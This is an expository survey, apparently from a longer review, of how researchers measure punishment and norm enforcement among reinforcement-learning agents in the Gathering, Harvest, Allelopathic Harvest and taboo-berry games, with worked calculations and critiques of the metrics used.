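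Agents that are close together have more chances to zap each other and more to fight over. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) reports runs of Allelopathic Harvest on a map that walls divided into four quadrants, connected only in the middle. Agents zapped each other more on this map. The walls made it harder to escape a beam and forced agents to compete for local berries, so the increase is not a sign of stricter norms. Measuring zaps per opportunity would remove the effect of having more neighbors in range, but not the effect of the extra competition, which would need the same adjustment as the contested berries.

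If a researcher counts every moment when a target is in range as a chance to fire, the count includes moments when the beam is still recovering. Because recovery takes four steps, an agent that fires whenever it can would appear to pass up most of its chances. This underestimates zapping most where agents fire most.

Frozen targets distort the count in a similar way. An agent that has been hit stands still for 25 steps, and every neighbor facing it gets a new opportunity to zap it at each step. If the neighbors leave it alone, these unused opportunities lower the measured zap rate for the behavior that draws the most zaps. It makes sense to count hits on frozen agents separately, especially because a second hit carries a 10-point fine. The beam is also wide enough to hit a gray agent and a red agent standing side by side, so the log can show a zap against each even if the zapper was responding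 to only one.

Agents in training also zap at random, because they have to try actions to learn what they do. Random zaps hit everyone about equally, so they don't create a gap between free riders and planters, but they can make an existing preference for zapping free riders look weaker. Suppose agents zap free riders at a rate of 5% and planters at 1%, and exploration adds two percentage points to each rate. The difference stays at four points, but the log ratio falls from 1.61 to 0.85. If random zapping declines later in training, the log ratio rises again, which could be mistaken for a growing norm. Comparing groups at the same stage of training, or after learning has stopped, reduces this problem.

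As more agents comply, there are fewer deviations to punish. Suppose agents zap deviators at 5% of opportunities throughout training, but the number of opportunities falls from 2,000 to 40. The expected number of zaps falls from 100 to 2, although deviating is as risky as before. With 40 opportunities, there is about a one-in-eight chance of seeing no zaps, which could make a working norm look abandoned. Agents may also lose the habit of punishing. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect their classifier may forget how to classify a behavior that no longer occurs, after which the behavior can return.

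Rarity alone may provoke aggression. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, people and other animals tend to like what is familiar and usually find unexpected events unpleasant, so an observer may be unfriendly to someone who breaks a norm merely because the behavior is unusual. The paper explains much of people's apparent norm enforcement in this simple way. It is an open question whether learning agents react to rarity in the same way, but a researcher can test this by comparing how they respond to two equally rare behaviors. If agents in a red field zap blue planters far more than equally rare green planters, they are responding to something other than rarity.

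### Measuring the zapper's stake

A targeted zap may come from an agent that the behavior harmed, so it isn't necessarily third-party punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, classify punishment as direct when an agent punishes its own partner, and as third-party when the target was interacting with someone else. This distinction works when agents interact in pairs. In a berry field, agents have no partners and a replanted berry affects everyone a little, so the researcher has to ask what the zapper stood to gain or lose from the replanting.

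A simulation makes this measurable. Déletang and colleagues describe a simulator that can rewind an episode to any moment, change something and let a new branch run from there. Let $G_i$ be the reward that zapper $i$ collects from the game afterwards, leaving out any pseudoreward that the designer has added inside the agent. Two comparisons then give the stake:

$$\text{harm}_i = E[G_i \mid \text{no deviation}] - E[G_i \mid \text{deviation}],$$

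$$\text{gain}_i = E[G_i \mid \text{zap}] - E[G_i \mid \text{no zap}].$$

If the harm is clearly positive, the punishment is direct. If the gain is clearly positive, the zap is profitable, and if that gain is a berry the target would otherwise have eaten, it is a rivalry zap. The zap counts as third-party punishment only if both harm and gain are close to zero or negative. A single zap can be both direct and profitable, for example when an agent fires at a neighbor that has just replanted the agent's berries and is about to eat the last ripe one.

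The length of the branch affects the answer. A few dozen steps are enough to detect a berry won by freezing a rival. A longer branch also includes any benefit the zapper gets if the target behaves better afterwards, which counts as a material gain under a strict definition. Noise will hide very small harms, such as that from a single replanted berry, unless the researcher runs a great many branches, so the practical choice is to set a threshold for "no stake" and report it.

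An even more informative test compares zap rates as the planting's effect on the zapper's own reward varies. If agents often zap blue planters when the planting greatly reduces their reward but hardly ever when it doesn't affect their reward, they are mostly defending themselves. If they still zap blue planters much more often than red planters as that effect approaches zero, the excess is third-party punishment.

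Researchers can also design the experiment so that the punished act harms no one. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) included a taboo on eating a harmless berry, which rules out injury as a motive for punishing but does not address what the punisher gains.

Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive when agents can choose their partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that people tend to reward third-party punishers more than victims who punish, because punishing on one's own behalf looks selfish. An agent unaffected by a violation could therefore gain a lot from being seen to punish it. Agents might also punish cooperators to damage their reputations and become the more attractive partner. Hiding the punishment from future partners, as Cross and colleagues did with language models, removes most of the reputational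 motive.

In competitive settings, nearly every act of enforcement may benefit the enforcer. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents that compete for a limited total reward and can report one another for breaking norms stated in their prompts. In the simplest version, a reported agent is removed and earns nothing from then on. An agent therefore has a reason to report a rival whether or not the rival broke a norm, much as it would have a reason to zap a competitor. The study also includes a function that determines from an agent's record whether it violated the norms, so researchers can compare how often violators and compliant agents are reported. A higher rate for violators would show that reporting was selective, but the reporters would still have a stake in the outcome.

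### Tests by intervention

Statistically adjusting logged data can remove only the influences that the researcher recorded, but an experiment can remove others by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. The researcher should turn off learning in the tested agents during the experiment, or their behavior will shift as they learn from the change.

A researcher can test how a group treats deviators by adding a scripted one. In a red field, a simple program walks a fixed route and replants berries at fixed points, using blue in half the episodes and red in the other half. If the residents zap the blue planter more often, the difference can't come from its route or from a habit of starting fights, since these are the same in both halves. Equal rates would suggest that the gap in the original log came from position or rivalry. Scripting also produces plenty of deviations in a group that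 has almost stopped deviating. But if the residents ignore the blue planter after a long time without meeting one, they may have enforced the norm earlier and lost the habit.

The scripted planter changes both its behavior and its color, so a second test has to separate them. The researcher makes an agent that has been planting red berries look gray, without changing its behavior. In other episodes, a free rider appears in red. If residents mostly zap the agent that looks gray, they are using color to decide whom to zap. This is compatible with a norm against free riding, because color is normally good evidence of free riding, and people too may punish an innocent person on misleading evidence. If residents mostly zap the free rider even when it looks red, they are responding to its conduct or to its position near the berries. If repainting makes no difference and residents zap free riders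 and planters in the same place equally often, there is no sign of targeting.

Removing the ripe berries directly tests whether rivalry drives the zapping. In the invented example, the competitors' zap rate would fall to 1% for both free riders and planters, while the enforcers would still zap free riders at 8.2% and planters at 2.8%.

A gap that remains in a field without berries is strong evidence that nobody is fighting over food at that moment, but it doesn't show why the agents learned to zap free riders. Gray agents were usually competitors for berries during training, so an agent might have learned to fire at gray as a shortcut, much as the agent in the maze learned to follow the floor. One way to check is to let the agents resume learning in games where gray agents no longer compete with them. The zaps should fade if they were only a shortcut to berries, but persist if a pseudoreward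 supports them.

The most controlled test places one trained agent in a room with a single target and no berries, so no other agents can block the beam or be hit by accident. The researcher varies the target's color or behavior and repeats the test with each member of the group. If fourteen of sixteen agents zap a blue planter more often than a red one, the disposition is widespread, whereas two of sixteen would mean that a couple of agents that fire unusually often produced the gap in the log. The firing rates won't carry over to the field, where firing takes time the agent could spend eating.

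## Zapping without a built-in norm: Gathering, Harvest and Allelopathic Harvest

Between 2017 and 2020, DeepMind researchers built three games in which agents can zap each other but have no built-in rule about what to disapprove of. The agents are small neural networks that learn only from the reward for what they eat, and a hit brings the zapper no points. Zapping that persists through training should therefore help the zapper get more food. The games are a useful baseline for how much zapping can arise from competition alone.

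| Game | Agents | What the beam does | How the researchers measured zapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (2017) | 2 | Two hits remove the target, for a time that the researchers vary | Shots per step with both agents in play |
| Harvest (2017) | 12 | One hit removes the target for 25 steps | Average number of agents in play |
| Allelopathic Harvest (2020) | 24 | One hit removes the target for 200 steps | Total zapping |

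### Gathering: two agents and too few apples

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. An apple grows back a fixed time after an agent eats it, so neither agent can damage the supply. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) notes that competition over the apples is the only possible motive for removing the other agent.

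The measure of aggression was the number of times an agent fired, divided by the number of steps in which both agents were in play. This corrects for time when there is no rival to hit, but it is cruder than a rate per sanctioning opportunity because it counts shots that miss and steps when the rival is out of range.

The researchers trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps while varying how fast apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary for general readers, reports that the agents learned to coexist peacefully when apples were plentiful.

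A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that apples grow back at a total rate of $\rho$ per step and that one agent can collect at most $c$ per step. Two agents that share equally each collect the smaller of $\rho/2$ and $c$, while an agent on its own collects the smaller of $\rho$ and $c$. Removing the rival for $N$ steps therefore gains

$$N \times \left[\min(\rho, c) - \min(\rho/2, c)\right].$$

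If apples grow back at $2c$ or faster, the gain is zero, because each agent is already collecting as fast as it can. If they grow back at $c$ or slower, the gain is $N\rho/2$, which is what the agent would have collected in $N$ steps of sharing. Zapping then gives a net gain as long as aiming and firing take less time than the removal lasts. The calculation leaves out retaliation and the discount on later rewards, but it reproduces the pattern without reference to the rival's conduct.

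The effects of changing the agents also fit competition. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards zapped more, since the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. Agents with larger networks also zapped more, which Leibo and his co-authors attribute to aiming at a moving opponent taking more capacity to learn than walking to an apple. Training on a larger store of past experience reduced zapping, probably because it helped agents more with dodging than with aiming.

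Leibo and colleagues treat frequent zapping as defection. They classed agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors, then matched them against each other. Most of the settings that formed a social dilemma had the payoff structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples.

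The zap in Gathering is thus closer to an offense than to a punishment. An agent might fire back at its attacker, but the firing rate doesn't distinguish retaliation from first strikes, and retaliation would be direct punishment anyway. Gathering has only two agents, so third-party punishment can't occur in it. The game shows that a high and stable rate of zapping can develop without a norm to enforce.

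### Harvest: something to disapprove of

In Harvest, also called the commons game, a group might reasonably want to punish agents that strip a patch of apples, because apples grow back only if others remain nearby. An empty spot regrows its apple with a probability of 0.1 per step if at least five apples remain within two squares, 0.05 if three or four remain, and 0.01 if one or two remain. The average wait is 10 steps in a dense patch but 100 steps in a sparse one. Once an agent takes the last apple in a patch, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

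Each agent benefits from eating quickly, but the group needs its members to hold back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), twelve agents learn the game independently and can remove one another for 25 steps at a time.

In earlier experiments, people could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with removal, which they consider more realistic because it affects the game itself and not only the scores. However, removal is harder to interpret than a fine. A fined player can keep eating, so the punisher gets no extra apples right away, but a removed agent leaves its apples to everyone else, including the zapper.

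### What the peace score measures

To describe how a whole group behaves, Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures. Efficiency is the total reward, equality is how evenly the agents share it, and sustainability is the average time in the episode at which they collect it. The fourth measure, peace, is the average number of agents in play at each step. With $N$ agents and $T$ steps, it is

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\, E\left[NT - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_{i,t}\right],$$

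where $I_{i,t}$ is 1 if agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If nobody zaps, twelve agents score 12. Each hit takes an agent out for 25 of the 1,000 steps and so lowers the score by 0.025, unless the episode ends first. A score of 10 therefore corresponds to about 80 removals per episode.

The score would be the same whether those 80 removals hit agents that had stripped a patch or agents that had left it to regrow, and whether one agent or several made the hits. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), and it summarizes the amount of conflict well. But it can't show a norm, because it doesn't record what the targets had done.

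The groups went through three phases during training. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and ate the apples they came across. The beam brought them no benefit, so they gradually stopped using it, and peace rose while the orchard stayed healthy. They then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

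From about episode 1,500, the agents began to zap each other over the last apples, and later even when apples were more abundant. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues explain that zapping kept some agents out of the orchard at any given time, which gave the apples time to grow back. In a comparison without the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

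Agents started zapping each other when the shared resource was badly overused, and the resource then recovered. The recovery doesn't depend on which agents they zap, since removing any agent leaves fewer to consume the resource. An observer who looked only at these results could easily mistake the zapping for enforcement.

### Exclusion and territory

To examine how agents exclude each other, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them away and kept a healthy stock of apples there. It also earned more reward than the others, who exhausted the apples on the rest of the map. The agent with the beam had in effect made its area private, so it could leave apples on the trees to eat later.

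Holding back is much less attractive when agents can't keep others out, and this is still a problem for far more capable systems. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), teams of five language models played a version of Harvest with hidden rules for rewards and regrowth, and every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard going longest when it played with copies of itself, by waiting for apples to regrow. When it played with four other models that stripped the patches, it stopped waiting, and wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others".

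When all the agents had the beam, the layout of the map affected who benefited. Perolat and colleagues compared maps with walled regions and found more inequality where a region had a single entrance that was easy to guard. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally productive, but lasted when one region grew apples faster than the rest.

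The agents also zapped more than was best for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, however many others used it. The only stable outcome was for everyone to use it, although the average reward would have been highest if seven agents had not. Excessive zapping doesn't rule out a norm, since people also over-punish, but here the individual agent's gain explains the excess.

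A territory holder zaps intruders to protect its apples, not to judge their conduct. Even an intruder that leaves the last apples in each patch eats apples the holder could have had, so the holder benefits from removing it. Removing an intruder that strips patches may benefit the holder more, because it also saves the future growth. Holders might therefore zap intruders that strip patches more often, but this would be self-defense. Evidence of a norm would have to come from zaps by agents elsewhere on the map that had nothing to lose, and the four measures don't separate those zaps from the holder's.

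### Adding a judgment of conduct to Harvest

Where the game doesn't define a violation, researchers can define one themselves. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), for example, classifies zapping "non-defective agents" in Harvest as defection. This classification is part of the analysis and doesn't show that the agents themselves distinguish between defective and non-defective targets.

Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, goes further by measuring whom the agents zap. In this version of Harvest, ten agents have reputations between −1 and 1, which depend on what others see them do. An agent's reputation falls if another agent sees it eat one of the last two apples in view, or sees it where no apples remain. It also falls if the agent zaps someone whose reputation isn't negative. Each agent receives its own reputation as extra reward. Wu calculates "punishment accuracy", the share of zaps that hit agents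 with a negative reputation.

Accuracy was lowest among the baseline agents, which learned only from apples, and highest when agents shared their opinions with the whole group. This fits the view that zapping in ordinary Harvest is relatively indiscriminate. But accuracy is the share of zaps that hit agents with a bad reputation, so it depends on how many such agents there are. If eight of ten agents have a bad reputation, zapping at random gives an accuracy of about 80%. The higher accuracy in the other groups is also weak evidence about norms that arise without help, because Wu's reward penalized agents for zapping those in good standing.

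Wu's baseline results also suggest that zapping may not reliably rescue the orchard. Average returns peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to exhaust the supply. Returns did not recover as they did for Perolat and colleagues, although the two studies differ in the number of agents and other details. With reputation, average returns in Wu's study rose above 110.

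### Allelopathic Harvest: the original game

Unlike Gathering and Harvest, Allelopathic Harvest gives agents a choice between equally workable options, namely which color of berry to grow. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* introduced the game and studied whether a group can settle on a color by something like habit. "Model-free" agents gradually adjust how they value situations and actions from experience, without using a model of the game to plan ahead.

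The original game has 24 agents and five berry colors, while the version Vinitsky and colleagues used later has sixteen agents and three colors. Each episode of the original starts with 685 berry plants, 137 of each color. Favorite berries are worth 2 and others 1 in both versions, but in the original's standard setup, six agents favor each of four colors and nobody favors the fifth.

A berry's chance of ripening rises more than proportionally with the number of plants of its color, so the last few plants needed for a single-color field add more than the first few. (The paper's appendix gives the chance of ripening per step as $0.0000025b + 0.000009b^3$ for $b$ plants of a color. This must contain an error, because it comes to about 23 for the 137 plants that each color starts with, and a probability can't exceed 1.)

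Each avatar shows the color its agent last planted, as in the later version, but the original rules don't mention resetting the color when the agent eats. An agent that planted red once and then only ate would therefore still look like a red planter, so color doesn't reliably show who is free riding in this version.

A hit removes the target for 200 of the episode's 8,000 steps but takes away no points. The beam also needs 200 steps to recover, so an agent can fire at most about 40 times per episode. This limit gives an agent reason to save its shots for when they benefit it most.

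### Measuring a convention without looking at sanctions

The paper defines the degree of convention by how far the group's behavior is from what its members would produce without coordinating. It describes the group's behavior by the share of berries in each color, averaged over play. Call this list of shares $\Sigma$. For the uncoordinated baseline, it assumes that every agent works only for its own favorite color and that all are equally able to do so. The share of each color in the baseline, $\Sigma_{TS}$, is then the share of agents that favor it. The degree of convention is

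$$C = M(\Sigma_{TS}, \Sigma),$$

where $M$ can be any measure of the distance between two distributions.

For example, one set of runs had 11 agents that favored red and groups of 5, 4 and 4 that each favored another color. The baseline is therefore 46% red, 21%, 17% and 17% for the other three favorites, and none of the fifth color. Suppose the field ends up 70% red, with 10% in each of the other three. If $M$ is half the sum of the absolute differences, then $C$, which is calculated without counting zaps, is 0.24. This means 24% of the field differs from what uncoordinated agents would grow.

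However, the distance can be misleading on its own. If nobody planted anything, the field would keep its original 20% of each color, and by the same measure $C$ would be 0.27, higher than for a field that is mostly red. Showing that the group has settled on a color also requires knowing in which direction the mix of colors has shifted and who shifted it.

In the long training runs, each group at first mostly planted its own favorite color. As red spread, the agents that favored blue began to plant it, and later so did those that favored yellow, although a red berry was worth only half as much to them as their favorite. Total planting fell, which suggests that agents were undoing each other's work less often. The switch to red is good evidence of a convention, since agents would have little reason to plant a color they like less if others weren't also planting it.

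The convention was incomplete because once about 58% of the field had one color, agents did better by eating than by planting more of it, even when they all had the same favorite. A norm against free riding might have led them to plant more, but we can't tell from the color shares whether they had begun to form one.

### What happened with and without the beam

A convention shouldn't need punishment, and one experiment supports this directly. Agents with four different favorite berry colors started each episode in an all-yellow field. They soon learned to leave it yellow, without zapping or replanting, and ate as many berries as a group in which everyone favored yellow.

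To test what the beam contributed, the researchers disabled it in runs that began with five equally common colors. The groups then settled on a color more thoroughly than with the beam, as shown by the lower entropy of their colors, $-\sum_k b_k \ln b_k$, where $b_k$ is the share of color $k$. This entropy is 1.61 for an even mix of five colors and 0 for a single color. The threat of being zapped could in principle keep agents in line without any zaps, but agents without a beam can't make that threat, so these conventions can't have depended on it.

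This result doesn't show that punishment hinders conventions in general, because agents can use the beam both to punish planters and to keep competitors away from berries, and disabling it prevents both. An agent removed by the beam also can't help with planting for 200 steps. The harm may have come entirely from fights over food, in which case punishing only agents that plant the wrong color might still help.

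Groups concentrated on fewer colors and earned more when all colors were equally valuable to every agent. Agents zapped more on the walled map described earlier. When groups started from a mixed field, those with four different favorite colors among their members zapped more than those with one.

This last difference is the closest the paper comes to evidence of enforcement, and it has at least two explanations. Agents may have zapped those who planted a rival color, or they may have fought more because their disagreement left fewer ripe berries. The researchers report only total zapping in each setting, with no breakdown by the target's color, favorite berry or recent behavior. The paper therefore doesn't show whether any of the zaps supported the convention, which it establishes from the berries alone.

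## Taboo berries: enforcement of a rule set by the experimenters

Zaps in Gathering, Harvest and Allelopathic Harvest are hard to interpret because agents also zap to get food, and because nobody has decided which behavior the zaps should punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They provided enough berries that agents had little reason to compete, chose in advance which berries would be taboo, and rewarded agents for punishing anyone who ate one. The study extends a 2020 paper on silly rules by four of the same researchers. It is about how agents learn to enforce and follow a rule, not where the rule comes from.

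### Poison and marks

Each population has 12 agents, and eight of them, chosen at random, play in each 1,000-step episode. The berries come in 24 colors and are worth 4 points each. A hit from the beam takes points from its target but leaves it in the game, so zapping a neighbor doesn't reduce competition for berries.

Pink berries are poisonous. One hundred steps after an agent eats one, the value of each further berry falls from 4 points to 1. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and met other agents, so it can't easily work out what caused the drop. Tracing a reward or loss back to the action that produced it is called the credit assignment problem. Discounting makes the problem harder, since a loss 100 steps away counts for little more than a third of an immediate one.

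An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked with a color that the other agents can see but it can't. If it could see the mark, it would know immediately which berry was taboo. Instead, it finds out only when another agent zaps it, which also removes the mark.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions, and each population experienced only one of them:

- No rules: no berry is taboo, so agents never get a mark. Five populations trained in this condition.
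- Important rule: the poisonous berry is taboo. Fifteen populations trained in this condition.
- Silly rule: the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo. Another fifteen populations trained in this condition.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the term "silly rule" for an enforced rule whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, as with many dress codes, though the people who live by such rules usually don't find them silly. People also tend to follow arbitrary rules without enforcement. In the baseline experiments of *Why people follow rules*, 55–70% of participants obeyed an arbitrary and costly rule even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. The berry-eating agents start training without this tendency, so only punishment can teach them to avoid the harmless taboo berry.

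### When a zap pays

A zap always takes 35 points from its target. The zapper loses 20 points but, if the target is marked, also receives the 35 that the target loses.

| Target | Zapper | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Suppose the zapper believes that its target is marked with probability $p$. The zap pays on average if

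$$15p - 20(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%.$$

The true threshold is higher because aiming and chasing take time that the agent could spend eating. If the agent gives up $k$ berries worth 4 points each to make a zap, $p$ has to exceed $(20 + 4k)/35$. The threshold is 80% for two berries, and at four berries even a certain hit on a marked agent loses points overall. A poisoned agent gives up only 1 point per berry, so it has more reason to go after marked agents than a healthy agent does. This may help enforcement get started, since many agents are still eating pink berries early in training.

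The game therefore rewards accurate targeting directly. An agent that fires at random loses points unless more than four in seven of the agents it hits are marked. Marked agents could be that common early on, if nobody punishes and marks build up, but every successful punishment removes a mark, and agents that avoid taboo berries never get one.

The agents don't have to judge anyone's conduct, because the game marks rule-breakers with a color. A punisher only has to recognize that color, not know which berry caused it. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare acts unlawful, but ordinary citizens did the punishing and could take an outlaw's property without repercussions.

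### Punishment first, compliance later

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the share of time they spent poisoned did not fall throughout training. In both conditions with a taboo, this share soon dropped below the no-taboo level. After the initial learning, the groups with a taboo also earned more total reward than those without one, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

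The agents learned the necessary skills in a consistent order. They first learned to zap unmarked agents less, and did so fastest in the condition without rules, where zapping is never rewarded. Zaps on marked agents then rose sharply. Agents began to eat fewer taboo berries only later, and zaps on marked agents declined at the same time.

These figures are counts per episode, not rates per opportunity to punish, but the early rise still suggests better enforcement. Zaps on marked agents increased while the time agents spent marked fell, so agents punished successfully more often despite having less time to do so. The later decline in zaps doesn't mean that enforcement weakened, since there were fewer violations to punish.

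The time agents spend marked can fall because they have stopped eating taboo berries or because punishers catch violators sooner, which removes their marks. Köster and colleagues therefore also counted the taboo berries eaten, and that count shows that agents learned to comply.

The order makes sense given what a violator can learn. If others take 80 steps to catch it, the fine arrives almost as late as the effects of the poison, and if they rarely catch it, it may learn that eating the berry is safe. Once the others are good at spotting and hitting marked agents, the fine comes soon after the berry, so the violator can learn much more easily to connect the two. The fine is also large, equal to what the poison takes from about twelve later berries.

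### Why a silly rule helped

With a second taboo, agents at first broke the rules more often because they had two kinds of berry to avoid. This gave other agents more chances to practice punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but agents have to learn to avoid each color of taboo berry separately. Practice in punishing agents that ate the harmless berry therefore also made the punishers better at punishing those that ate the poisonous one.

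The agents with two taboos learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly. Later in training, they also ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo, although twice as many kinds were available to them.

Köster and colleagues tested whether the groups were better off overall by dividing training into ten periods and comparing the total reward of the two conditions in each period. They treated each population as one data point.

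| Period | Test of the silly rule's advantage | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | t(28) = 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | t(28) = 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | t(28) = 2.43 | 0.022 |

With ten tests, the usual Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005, and only the results for the fourth and fifth periods meet it. The advantage was temporary but large, since with 15 populations in each condition, the result for the fourth period corresponds to a gap between conditions of about 1.4 standard deviations across populations. An earlier manuscript of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), gives the same test values but assigns them inconsistently to periods three to six.

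In the remaining periods, the silly rule did not significantly increase total reward. The agents still avoided poison better with the rule than without it, so something else must have reduced their reward. The 2021 manuscript suggests two possible causes, the burden of maintaining a useless rule and a clumsy kind of caution, such as moving more slowly in general. Caution seems the more likely explanation late in training, when the groups with two taboos had fewer violations to punish and were giving up only one harmless color out of 23.

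A silly rule thus speeds up learning while agents are still bad at enforcement, and helps less once they are good at it. Köster and colleagues don't conclude that human societies have silly rules for this reason. That would also require showing that individuals who ignore such rules don't do better than those who keep them.

### Early punishment and later poisoning

If practice in enforcement is what helps, populations that punish more early in training should spend less time poisoned later. Köster and colleagues compared the amount of punishment in the first 200 million steps, a fifth of training, with the time spent poisoned in the next 200 million. They then repeated the comparison using tests of single agents, which they call probes.

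| Correlation between early punishment and later poisoning | Important rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|
| In the full game | −0.79 (p = 0.0004) | −0.39 (p = 0.15) |
| In the single-agent probes | −0.86 (p < 0.0001) | −0.46 (p = 0.085) |

The correlation is strong with one taboo, but weaker and not statistically significant with two. The 2021 manuscript reports a somewhat stronger correlation for the full game with two taboos (−0.5, p = 0.057). It also offers a reasonable explanation for the difference between the conditions: nearly all populations with two taboos punished a lot, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity hardly varies.

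In each probe, the researchers took a trained agent out of its group, switched off its learning and put it in a small room with one object, either a berry or another agent. They measured how long it took to eat the berry or zap the other agent, and ended the trial after 30 steps if it had done neither. They saved 20 versions of each agent over the course of training and tested each version 20 times with each object.

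Agents trained with one or two taboos learned to avoid the poisonous pink berry, while agents trained without rules did not. Agents trained with two taboos also avoided the second taboo berry, which was harmless. They avoided the poisonous berry more than agents trained with one taboo did, and they were quicker to zap a marked agent.

The researchers didn't include an unmarked agent among the objects in the probes, so the probes show that agents readily zap a marked target but not that they would spare an unmarked one. The evidence for selective punishment comes from the full game, where zaps on unmarked agents fell while zaps on marked agents rose. Köster and colleagues also averaged the results over all 12 agents in a population, so the results don't show whether every agent punished or only some did.

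The probes don't establish what caused the lower rate of poisoning either, though Köster and colleagues present them as a response to the worry that everything in the full game affects everything else. A population that learns quickly in general would punish early and avoid poison early in the probes as well as in the game. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, because the researchers added the second taboo themselves. It shows that the extra taboo improved learning, but not that practice in punishing was the reason, since agents in that condition were also punished more. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping a single taboo and adding scripted agents that carry marks, so that the learners could practice punishing without being punished more themselves.

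### Silly rules as information about others

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield had earlier proposed another benefit of silly rules, which doesn't depend on practice. In their model, everyone already knows the rules and how to punish, but doesn't know how many others in the group are willing to punish.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men make arrows 1.4 to 1.7 meters long, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although much of this doesn't help them hunt. One man makes 2.3-meter arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the mockery as better evidence of a rule than the uselessness of the practice. Researchers make the same inference from zaps.

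Each simulated group has 100 members. Some always punish outsiders who break rules, and the rest never do. In each interaction, two members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the potential victim scores nothing either way but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero.

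Ignoring the cost of signaling described below, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. A member that has seen $\alpha$ punishers and $\beta$ non-punishers, counting its initial beliefs as observations, estimates the share of punishers as $\alpha/(\alpha + \beta)$. Suppose the true share is 60%. After ten interactions, all involving important rules, the standard error of the observed share is about 15 percentage points, too large to tell 60% from 50%. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, the member sees about 100 bystanders in the same period, and the standard error falls to about 5 points.

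Punishers lose a small fraction of a point in every interaction to signal that they would punish. If each signal takes 0.02 points and there are nine silly interactions for each important one, a punisher loses a total of 0.2 points for each important interaction. The expected benefit is only 0.1 points, because a member is the victim half the time and then gains 0.2 on average. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules did collapse quickly when each signal took 0.02 points.

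At lower costs, silly rules helped when members became unsure of one another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the share of punishers at 60% but made members' initial beliefs so weak that meeting one non-punisher would lower their estimate of that share from 60% to 40%. About 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules were more likely to collapse, and those that survived lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

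This model assumes that a member who punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones. If people in a real group enforced the dress code strictly but ignored theft, someone who watched them enforce the dress code would wrongly feel safe from theft. The agents in the berry game meet this assumption because all marks look alike and carry the same reward.

Punishment alone doesn't show how useful a rule is. The agents have the same reason to zap violators of either taboo, so an observer could learn from the zaps which berries were forbidden but not which one was poisonous. Researchers have since used arbitrary rules for this reason, for example in *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark in which a newcomer has to infer a group's hidden norm.

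### Punishers who collect a bounty

The punishers in the berry game have no stake in what others eat, because the poison affects only the agent that ate it and there are enough berries for everyone. This makes them better third parties than the bystanders in Allelopathic Harvest, where every replanted berry slightly changes everyone's harvest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an important rule as one that directly benefits someone else when it is followed, so even the taboo on poison would count as a silly rule by their definition.

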